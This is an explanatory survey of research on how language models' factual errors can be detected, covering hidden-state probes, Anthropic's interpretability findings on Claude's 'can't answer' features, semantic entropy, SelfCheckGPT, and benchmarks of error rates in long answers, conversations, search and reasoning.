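The signal in a model's hidden states doesn't always show up in what the model says about itself. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller model whether it was sure it knew a certain player or song, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. A self-check that asks the model for its own verdict may therefore miss the warning in its hidden states.

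### A refusal that familiar names suppress

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with an approximate copy that has 30 million features, many of them interpretable, and diagrammed which features activated which others. They then tested the diagrams by changing features in the real model.

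One group of features, which the researchers label "can't answer", is active by default when a user asks the assistant something. It stays active when the name is unfamiliar. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no record of him. The name Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude answers "basketball". When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

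This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed them, Claude declined to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a coauthor of Lindsey's, Claude declined without any intervention.

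Some other interventions unexpectedly fell short. Turning up the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and most of the changes had to be very large compared with normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes. The Karpathy case is therefore good evidence that false familiarity can lead Claude to invent a fact, but it can't show how many of Claude's errors arise this way.

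### Training a probe

Features like these take a lot of work to find. A probe is simpler, and needs only a set of questions with known answers:

1. The model answers each question, and the researcher saves the hidden state from one layer at one token.
2. The researcher marks each answer right or wrong.
3. A small classifier learns a weight for each number in the hidden state, so that the weighted sum separates right answers from wrong ones.
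4. The researcher tests the classifier on questions that it did not see in training.

The usual classifier computes

probability of an error = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b a constant. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe had learned the weights 0.8 and 0.5 with b = −0.3. The sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, which gives a 69% probability of an error.

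The strength of the signal depends heavily on which token is used. Earlier studies often used the last token of the response, but Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found a stronger signal at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA for two small chat models.

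| What the detector reads | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement of whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Lowest token score within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The third row shows that a probe can predict many errors before the model writes anything. At that point, the probe can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question right, and it can't distinguish between two answers to the same question.

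Probes carried over poorly to kinds of question they had not been trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Their scoring was generous, because a probe that ranked every answer in the wrong order would have counted as perfect. Even so, the probes rarely did better on unfamiliar datasets than a simple check of the token scores. Most of the exceptions involved training and testing on similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. There seems to be no single signal for truth that a probe can learn from one dataset and use on all the others.

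### The right answer inside, the wrong one outside

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select the one most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried. The gain was small on questions the model usually answered correctly, but reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases where its answers were mostly wrong or no single answer clearly dominated. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still consistently give a wrong one.

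The gains for individual groups of questions exaggerate this somewhat. If the researchers select questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong, almost any other way of choosing an answer will look better. The overall improvement doesn't have this problem. But the probe chose among answers that the model had already written, so the result shows that the hidden states differ between a right and a wrong answer once the model has stated them, not that the model had settled on the right answer beforehand.

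The probes were also much better at recognising some errors than others. When a model gave more than ten different answers in 30 attempts, a probe could identify this from a single answer with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. When the model repeated the same wrong answer in at least half of its attempts, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers an explanation. If an error comes from a strong but misleading association with the subject, the model produces it by much the same process as a true fact, and the hidden states look alike. On such errors, detectors that read Llama's hidden states had AUROCs of about 0.48 to 0.69. Claude's answer about Karpathy may be an error of this type, because he is well known for work on deep learning.

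### Predicting disagreement instead of truth

Researchers can also train a probe to predict whether a model's answers will vary, without marking any answers as right or wrong. For each question, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, saved the hidden state from one greedy answer, then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and calculated their semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over different meanings. They then trained the probe to tell from the hidden state whether a question had high or low entropy. The trained probe needs only one answer, or just the question, so the model doesn't have to generate ten more.

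To test whether the probe tracks the model's uncertainty, researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data had included no such passages.

On familiar datasets, these probes caught errors about as well as probes trained on right and wrong answers. On new datasets they did better, by 2 to 11 points of AUROC (out of 100) depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, whereas a probe for correctness may learn which topics in its training data were difficult. The uncertainty probes still did worse than sampling ten answers. Like semantic entropy, they can't be expected to catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

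### Flagging names and dates as the model writes

Most of these experiments used short answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to score every token of a long answer as the model writes it. They focused on names, dates, citations and similar items because software can match these to exact tokens. They labeled the training answers by having Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each item and mark it as supported or not.

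They tested two kinds of probe. A linear probe only reads the hidden states. A LoRA probe also adds small trainable adjustments to the model's layers, which improves detection but can change what the model writes. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
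| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes learned from thousands of labelled answers and semantic entropy used none, so some advantage is expected. But the probes also did better on medical and mathematical questions, which were not in their training data. On short answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a simple measure of token uncertainty beat the linear probe, 0.94 to 0.92. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones.

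In LongFact, the best probe caught 72% of the unsupported items at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. If 100 out of 1,000 names and dates were false, it would catch 72 and raise 90 false alarms. The labels also contain errors, so some of the probe's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels. When the researchers inserted 904 false details into Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

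Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop an answer and replace it with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score was too high. On SimpleQA, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping answers this way raised the accuracy on attempted questions, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They consider the method too unreliable for practical use.

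### What hidden states add

A probe with a high AUROC may still find nothing that simpler checks would miss. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a detector from everything outside the hidden states, including the question, the answer, the token scores and the agreement between samples, and then measured how much a probe improved it. With two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, adding the probe raised AUROC by 0.002 and 0.004 when the models had to recall the codes of known cybersecurity weaknesses and attack techniques, and by 0.03 and 0.06 on multiple-choice questions.

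The first gain had little room to be larger, because for one of the models the code alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98. The comparison detector also learned from marked answers, so it is stronger than an ordinary self-check. The results suggest that much of what a probe detects is also available from the model's outputs, though they don't make probes useless.

More complicated probes may not help much either. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports a controlled test on three models with about 7 billion parameters. Most of the signal lay along a single direction, the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of answer. A simple linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 and matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs. Removing that direction from the hidden states reduced detection to chance. This shows that the probe relies on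 that direction, but not whether the model uses it to produce its answer.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested that by steering models along the directions its probes had found, and corrected 0% of the errors. The directions may reflect something that accompanies errors without causing them, such as a confident style. Steering also can't supply a fact that a model never stored, and the models tested were small (117 million to 7 billion parameters).

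## Do long answers, reasoning and conversation add factual errors?

In most of the experiments on hidden states, researchers asked a model for one short fact at a time. People also ask chatbots for biographies, legal advice and long reports, and longer answers contain more claims that could be false. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false and the errors are independent, an answer with 50 claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one false claim. Researchers have tested whether individual claims also become less reliable when a model writes at length, continues a conversation or reasons before it answers.

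### Five facts, alone and together

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested models on the same facts in short and long answers. Their test, SLAQ, covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half popular and half obscure. For each topic, an OpenAI model generated five short questions and one long question covering the same five facts. The researchers checked all the questions by hand, then put them to 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, which were generated with greedy decoding, and agreed with a human grader on 92% of the short answers and 95% of the long ones.

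All but the two smallest models did better on the short questions. For 73% to 78% of the facts, a model was either right both times or wrong both times. Two wrong answers count as consistent even if they differ, such as "264 to 243 BCE" and "264 to 241 AD" when the correct dates are 264 to 241 BCE. For the remaining quarter or so, the model was right in only one format, usually the short one. When only the short answer was right, the model could produce the fact but failed to do so in the longer answer.

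Obaid ul Islam and colleagues take the narrow range, 73% to 78%, as a sign that this level of consistency is built into language models. But chance makes the models look more alike than they are. A model that is right 25% of the time in each format would be consistent on about 63% of the facts by chance alone, because it would usually be wrong twice. At 50% accuracy, the figure would be 50%. Relative to chance, the more accurate models were also more consistent.

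In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. The researchers attribute this to the growing load of handling several requests at once. But most models got 30% to 50% of the short questions right, so they got the first fact in a long answer right at least as often as a typical fact asked alone. That suggests the first facts were easier, perhaps because the question writer started with the best-known ones. Shuffling the five questions would show how much of the fall is due to position.

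Right and wrong answers also came in runs. Accuracy on the next fact rose from 30% to 57% as a run of right answers grew to four, and fell from 45% to 24% as a run of wrong answers grew to three. An early mistake may have caused the later ones, but a model that gets three facts about an obscure village wrong probably knows little about the village, which could also explain the run.

The researchers also switched off parts of four small Qwen models, one at a time, to find out which parts each answer depended on. Facts that a model got right in both formats relied on more of the same parts than facts it got right in only one. A classifier could use this overlap to predict, with 76% accuracy, whether a fact was one the model got right in both formats or in only one. The method needs both answers and full access to the model, so it is more useful for explaining these failures than for catching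 them.

### Does one false claim cause the next?

Earlier researchers used "snowballing" to describe a model committing to a false claim and then adding more false claims to justify it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tried to separate these errors from those the model would have made anyway. Models from three open families, the largest with 32 billion parameters, wrote long answers without reasoning first. Claude then split the answers into claims and searched the web for evidence of each.

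The basic comparison is between claims that follow a false claim and claims that follow a true one. Like the runs in SLAQ, it may simply reflect how well the model knows the subject. Chakrabarti therefore repeated it using only answers that contained both true and false claims, which leaves out subjects the model got entirely right or entirely wrong. These are the results for four Qwen3 models:

| Parameters | False after a true claim (%) | False after a false claim (%) | Ratio |
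|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74 | 80 | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48 | 68 | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39 | 60 | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29 | 50 | 1.71 |

For the largest of these models, the ratio was 2.85 before the restriction, so much of the apparent snowballing came from the choice of subject. Some of the remaining effect may come from uneven knowledge within a subject. A model may know about a scientist's education but not her later career, and claims about the same part of her life tend to appear together.

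The ratio rises with model size, but from 1.7 billion parameters upwards the difference between the two columns stays at about 20 percentage points. Larger models make fewer errors after both true and false claims, and the ratio rises because errors after true claims fall by a larger proportion.

A similar problem affects the paper's main conclusion, that larger models are less reliable. Chakrabarti estimated how often claims were false at the start of an answer and how much that rate rose by the end. The table shows both estimates for the Qwen3 models on prompts based on LongFact, along with the end rate calculated from them.

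| Parameters | False at the start (%) | Relative rise (%) | False at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63 | 14 | ≈72 |
| 1.7 billion | 38 | 49 | ≈57 |
| 4 billion | 27 | 87 | ≈49 |
| 8 billion | 21 | 97 | ≈42 |
| 14 billion | 19 | 82 | ≈34 |
| 32 billion | 11 | 153 | ≈28 |

Every model in the table makes more errors late in an answer, and the relative rise is generally larger for the larger models. But each model makes fewer errors than the next smaller one, both at the start and at the end. The headline figure, a 39-fold increase in the relative rise, comes from a test on biographies in which the 1.7-billion-parameter model started with about 90% of its claims false, so its error rate could hardly rise. The 32-billion-parameter model started at 14%, and its error rate more than tripled. Even in the best of these models, the accuracy of the first few sentences is a poor guide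 to the accuracy of the rest of the answer.

### Confident again after one token

To look for a cause, Chakrabarti compared each model with a larger reference model, usually from the same family, at every token. For a candidate token x, the disagreement between them is

δ(x) = log p(x) − log r(x)

where p is the probability from the model under test and r the probability from the reference model. Averaged over the tokens the first model might pick, the squared disagreement has two parts:

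average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The paper calls the average of δ "bias" and the variance "risk". Suppose a small model gives two birth years 50% each, while the larger model gives them 90% and 10%. The two values of δ are −0.59 and 1.61. The square of their average (0.51) is 0.26 and their variance is 1.21, so risk makes up about 82% of the total of squared bias and risk. The small model's own uncertainty can be computed from its probabilities alone, but computing the risk also requires the larger model's probabilities.

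Bias, risk and the model's own uncertainty all jumped at the first false claim in an answer. Uncertainty fell halfway back within one token, but risk took three to five. The model therefore soon looks confident again, while its predictions still differ from the larger model's.

Chakrabarti then adjusted the probabilities in six models wherever the larger model strongly favoured a token that the smaller one underrated. The adjustment reduced the variance of δ while keeping its average the same. For the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, the share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell from 35% to 13%. Across the six models, the best setting reduced this share by 35% to 74%. Trying to increase the variance did not help in four of the models, which is some evidence that an arbitrary change to the probabilities would not have worked as well.

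The intervention needs a larger model at every step, so it is not a self-check, and Chakrabarti presents the results as an upper limit. The results also don't settle whether one error causes the next, because the intervention changes how the model picks later words but leaves the first false claim in the text. A more direct test would correct that claim and let the model continue. Random word choice can't fully explain why false claims follow one another, because they still did when the models always picked the most likely next word.

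If a model regains its confidence right after an error, a check based on its uncertainty may miss the errors that follow. Chakrabarti tested this with semantic entropy, using 25 sampled answers per prompt. For each false claim, an entailment model judged whether each sample implied the claim, contradicted it or was neutral. The score was the entropy of the three shares:

H = −Σ share × ln(share)

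Semantic entropy (H) is 0.95 if 15 samples imply a claim, 5 contradict it and 5 are neutral, and 0 if all 25 fall into one group. In four Qwen3 models, the first false claim in a run had an average score of 0.26 to 0.37, while the false claims directly after it averaged 0.17 to 0.26. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims. Chakrabarti concludes that semantic entropy fails to detect errors after the first one.

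The comparison included only false claims. A detector has to separate false claims from true ones, and if true claims also score lower late in an answer, it may separate them as well there as it does earlier. The scoring method may also cause some of the low scores. Another answer that never mentions the subject of a claim counts as neutral, so a claim that appears in none of the other 25 answers scores 0, the same as a claim that all 25 confirm. Details that a model invents late in a long answer are likely to be missing from the other answers. Chakrabarti expects SelfCheckGPT to have the same weakness, but reports no results for it.

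### Errors over a conversation

In a chat, the model's earlier answers become part of its input, so a mistake can carry over from one reply to the next. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HalluHard* with 950 opening questions, 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. In one legal question, a mechanic on trial for assault had told someone the night before the crime that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to say whether a court may hear about that remark.

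After each of the first two answers, a second language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. Except on programming questions, the model under test is also told to cite a source for its factual claims. An automatic judge then takes up to five claims from each answer, looks for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim passes only if the source exists as cited and supports it. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but described its questions as time-sensitive, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A programming answer fails entirely if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

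Fan and colleagues define hallucination much as *HalluLens* does, as output that neither the model's training data nor its input supports, but they measure whether the cited source exists and supports the claim. A correct statement of the law fails if the cited page number is wrong, so their rates overstate how often the models state false facts. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 97% of decisions about whether a source existed and 88% of decisions about whether it supported the claim, but the comparison used claims from only ten answers.

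In law, research and medicine, the failure rate rose from turn to turn. Some models repeated their own mistakes. Of the 166 incorrect references GPT-5.2 gave in its first answers about research papers, 34 came back in later turns, compared with 10 of 256 for Claude Opus 4.5. Copying can explain only part of the rise, and the questions may explain some of the rest. The model writing the follow-ups was told to make them specific and focused, and specific facts are harder to recall. In programming, the failure rate fell over the conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the questions too, because they usually narrowed from building something to fixing one function. Asking the same follow-up questions in new conversations would show how much the earlier turns matter.

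### What web search changes

On short questions, search removes most errors. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, which is close to the highest score possible given the benchmark's faulty questions. Results on HalluHard are much worse. The table shows failure rates as a percentage of claims in the first three subjects and of answers in programming.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
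|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search lowered both averages, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on law, as did Claude on programming. These differences of 2 and 3 percentage points are small enough to be chance, given about 1,500 claims in one case and 600 answers in the other, but search brought no clear benefit in either case.

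Search was much better at preventing invented sources than at preventing false descriptions of real ones. On the research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Claude. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2 and from 84% to 30% for Claude. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. A model that finds a paper's title but can't read the paper is likely to guess at the details. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, so Claude's lower rate of unsupported claims may come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read.

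### Does reasoning add errors?

Reasoning before answering can help a model recall facts it has stored, as Calderon and colleagues found with facts from Wikipedia. Yet some reasoning models have had high error rates. The Day After AI's blog post *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* reports that OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had an error rate of about 33% on PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people, and that the smaller o4-mini had a higher rate. But a reasoning model, GPT-5 (Thinking), came first among the 37 models in the University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, which tested both factual errors and faithfulness. These comparisons alone can't show whether reasoning raises or lowers error rates, because the models also differ in other ways.

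Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is more informative. On HalluHard, reasoning lowered the average failure rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. But on questions about the programming language Python, reasoning raised both models' failure rates, from 29% to 35% for GPT-5 and from 23% to 30% for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V3.2's average rate was about the same without reasoning (75.8%) and with it (76.8%).

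Fan and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning on the legal questions. The last column gives the number of claims the judge could extract from the answers, up to 1,500.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Failed claims (%) | Claims taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 46.4 | 1,267 |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 28.8 | 1,449 |
| GPT-5.2 | medium | 33.5 | 1,472 |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 25.7 | 1,477 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | low | 46.2 | 1,184 |
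| Claude Opus 4.5 | medium | 44.7 | 1,389 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | high | 44.8 | 1,454 |

For GPT-5.2, a little reasoning helped a lot, and more reasoning made no consistent difference. Claude's failure rate hardly changed with more effort, but its answers became more detailed and cited more sources. Multiplying the last two columns gives about 547 failed claims at low effort and 651 at high effort, while the number of claims that passed rose from about 637 to 803. A reader of the longer answers would therefore encounter more errors but also learn more.

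### Reasoning and the decision to answer

A model can also avoid an error by declining to answer, but the evidence conflicts on how reasoning affects this. Fan and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found a harmful effect. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) warned that reinforcement learning can make a model less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reported that adding reasoning reduces abstention.

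Fan and colleagues ran their own test with 350 short questions. Some were about details of things that don't exist, such as the height of "Mount Everbriar" or who wrote an invented physics paper. Others were about details of real but little-known things, such as the size of a painting from a local gallery or the identifier of a paper with six citations. GPT-5.2 declined to answer much more often with reasoning than without it, especially on the little-known items. The DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

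The scoring used in training may explain why the studies disagree. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers never rewards declining to answer. When He and colleagues added a penalty for wrong answers, a small model learned to decline more often. *AbstentionBench* and Fan and colleagues tested finished models, whose developers may well have used different rewards. The amount of reasoning can also matter. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher hallucination rate at high reasoning effort than at medium.

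The models in the short-question test declined to answer about invented items more often than about little-known real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a guess about an obscure painting could be right because the training data contains some trace of it, which isn't true of an invented painting. This fits the Anthropic experiment in which Claude credited a well-known researcher with a famous paper he didn't write, but declined to name a paper by a less famous one.

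### The same model at 0.8% and 54%

The news site Aigazine reports that in OpenAI's own tests, on prompts designed to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.2 with thinking made incorrect claims in about 0.8% of cases, and 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. The same model's average failure rate on HalluHard without search was much higher, at 53.8%.

Both figures can be right, because the tests used different questions and counted failures differently. Fan and colleagues chose specialised subjects, included papers with as few as five citations, and required a source for each claim. OpenAI's prompts were closer to everyday use, where many questions concern well-known facts. The GPT-5 models also had an error rate of only about 1% on LongFact, whose subjects are well documented on the web, even without search. Because tests differ this much, it is unsafe to compare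 a long-answer error rate from one with a short-answer rate from another. SLAQ avoids this problem by testing the same model on the same facts in both short and long answers. The long answers contained more errors, but the increase was modest.

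## How does a model check its own factual claims?

Many self-checks adapt a method for solving reasoning problems. A model that works through a maths problem step by step can slip at any step. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) therefore proposed sampling several solutions to each problem and keeping the most common final answer:

chosen answer = the answer a with the largest Σₖ 1(sample k ends in a)

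Here 1(…) is 1 if the sample ends in a and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum counts votes. If five samples end in 18, 26, 18, 14 and 18, the method chooses 18. It worked better than a single greedy solution on every task with all four models in the experiments. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that different lines of reasoning often lead to the same right answer, whereas mistakes are likely to lead to different wrong ones.

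A self-check also counts how often a model's sampled answers agree, but uses the count to judge an answer instead of choosing one. It assumes that a model repeats the facts it has learned and varies the ones it invents. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", the word "footballer" has a high probability, because Messi probably appears many times in the training text. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so each sample may name a different one. Wei and colleagues found that, on SimpleQA, the answers a model repeated most often were the most likely to be correct.

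Agreement between a model's sampled answers is weaker evidence for a fact than for the solution to a maths problem. Maths solutions that reach the same number by different steps partly confirm each other, but a model that gives the same birthday twice may just be repeating one learned association, which can be false.

### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT applies the assumption to answers of several sentences. It needs only the text of the answers, and works in four steps:

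1. The model writes the main answer at temperature 0.
2. It responds to the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1.
3. A checker compares each sentence of the main answer with each of the 20 samples.
4. It averages the 20 results into a score for the sentence, from 0 (consistent) to 1 (inconsistent).

Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making the comparison in step 3. One uses an entailment model. The score for sentence i is

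S(i) = (1 ÷ N) Σₙ exp(z_c) ÷ [exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)]

where N is the number of samples, and z_c and z_e are the entailment model's scores for "contradiction" and "entailment" when it compares the sentence with sample n.

The formula leaves out the third option, "neutral". This keeps the score between 0 and 1, but it can count an irrelevant sample as evidence. Suppose a sample never mentions the subject of the sentence, and the entailment model gives "neutral" 90%, "contradiction" 8% and "entailment" 2%. The formula uses only the last two, so the sample gets a contradiction score of 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8.

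Another version replaces the entailment model with a language model. Each prompt contains one sample, the sentence, and the question "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" The checker converts "yes" to 0, "no" to 1 and anything else to 0.5, and again averages the results. If 4 samples produce "yes", 15 produce "no" and 1 produces something else, the sentence scores 15.5 ÷ 20 = 0.78.

With this wording, a sample should produce a "no" whether it contradicts a detail or leaves it out. A true but minor detail that appears only in the main answer will therefore look invented.

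The other three versions are simpler or less direct. One finds the sentence in each sample that is most similar to the one being checked, and measures how similar they are. Another writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and compares the answers based on the main text with those based on the samples. The third, which takes the least compute, counts words in the samples and scores the sentence by whichever of its words appears least often in them.

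### The test on GPT-3 biographies

To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages about 238 subjects, mostly people. Human annotators judged 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 33% partly false and 40% entirely false. This error rate is very high by current standards, which affects how to interpret the results.

The paper reports the area under the precision-recall curve. To compute it, a researcher ranks the sentences from most to least suspicious and moves down the list. At each point, precision is the share of sentences so far that are false, and recall is the share of all false sentences found so far. The area is roughly the average precision. A random ranking's precision equals the share of false sentences in the set at every point, so it would score 73 out of 100 here, not 50.

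The table gives the results for three tasks. The second task is to detect entirely false sentences, and it excludes biographies in which every sentence was entirely false.

| Method | False sentences (chance 73.0) | Entirely false sentences (chance 29.7) | Accurate sentences (chance 27.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's own token probabilities, averaged | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 41.0 | 58.5 |
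| Entailment model | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 |
| Yes/no prompt | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 |

The best-known score is 93.4, but random ranking would score 73.0. The prompt version closes about three quarters of the gap between chance and a perfect score on the first task, but only about a third on the second. It is much better at detecting when GPT-3 has little information about a person than at finding the invented sentences in a partly correct biography.

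The prompt version relied on ChatGPT, a more capable model, to compare GPT-3's sentences with GPT-3's samples. In a smaller test with four samples, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 make the comparisons itself. Its scores for whole passages had a correlation of 0.73 with human scores, compared with 0.76 for ChatGPT's. So GPT-3 could check its own text almost as well as ChatGPT could, although weaker models failed at the comparison.

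They also replaced the 20 sampled answers with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, which turns the self-check into a check against a source. The score on the first task barely changed, from 93.4 to 93.6. On the second, harder task of picking out particular false sentences, it rose from 53.2 to 65.3.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known version of semantic entropy comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*. It works as follows:

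1. The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1. It also answers once at temperature 0.1, and this answer stands for its best attempt.
2. An entailment model sorts the ten answers into groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other.
3. The checker works out the share p of the answers in each group and computes the entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose someone asks for a birthday, and six of the ten answers say 3 July, three say 15 June and one says 1 January. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

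semantic entropy = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

If all ten answers agree, they form one group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0, even if all ten are wrong. Ten different answers give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30.

Each question gets a single score, so the score doesn't identify which answer is right. In the birthday example it is 0.90 whether the best attempt was 3 July or 1 January. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes named the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. A doctor who saw high entropy would have reason to look the answer up, but couldn't tell from the score which variant was right.

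This counting version needs only the text of the answers. The paper's main version also uses token probabilities to give more weight to answers to which the model assigns a higher probability, but the two versions performed about equally well.

The method's new step is sorting answers by meaning. A simpler measure, called naive entropy in the paper, treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers and so overstates the model's uncertainty. The entailment model's input includes the question with each answer, because "Paris" alone doesn't imply "The capital of France is Paris".

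However, requiring entailment in both directions can cause the method to flag correct answers. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 correctly answered "1 October 1998", but some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The full date implies the year, but the year does not imply the full date, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged the answer.

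### Which errors semantic entropy is meant to catch

Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with three others on trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), questions typed into Google (NQ-Open) and school maths problems (SVAMP). They removed any passages that contained the answers. Six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered 400 test questions from each set, and GPT-4 marked their answers.

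Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy, 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states, and 0.698 for P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true. Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

The paper proposes semantic entropy as a test for what the researchers call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random draw could have changed them. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning and errors a model makes consistently because it learned them from false text. They write that the method "does not guarantee factuality".

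However, Farquhar and colleagues' AUROC of 0.790 counts every wrong answer, including the consistent ones, so they regard it as a lower limit on how well the method detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a main kind of error, since a classifier that could in theory spot other kinds did worse. That argument depends on how good the classifier was, and they trained theirs on at most 400 questions per set. The probes that Obeso and colleagues later trained on far more data clearly beat semantic entropy on TriviaQA, so the weak result in 2024 probably reflects the quality of the classifier as much as the kinds of error.

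### Semantic entropy for biographies

Comparing whole biographies in this way would not work well, because one sample may describe a person's family where another describes their career. To deal with this, Farquhar and colleagues turn each claim back into questions:

1. A language model splits the biography into claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
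3. The original model answers each question three more times, in as few words as possible.
4. The checker computes the semantic entropy of those three answers plus the original claim, then averages over the six questions.

They also relaxed the rule for grouping answers, so that two answers share a meaning if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. A year would now match a full date in that year. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", they set the entropy to its maximum.

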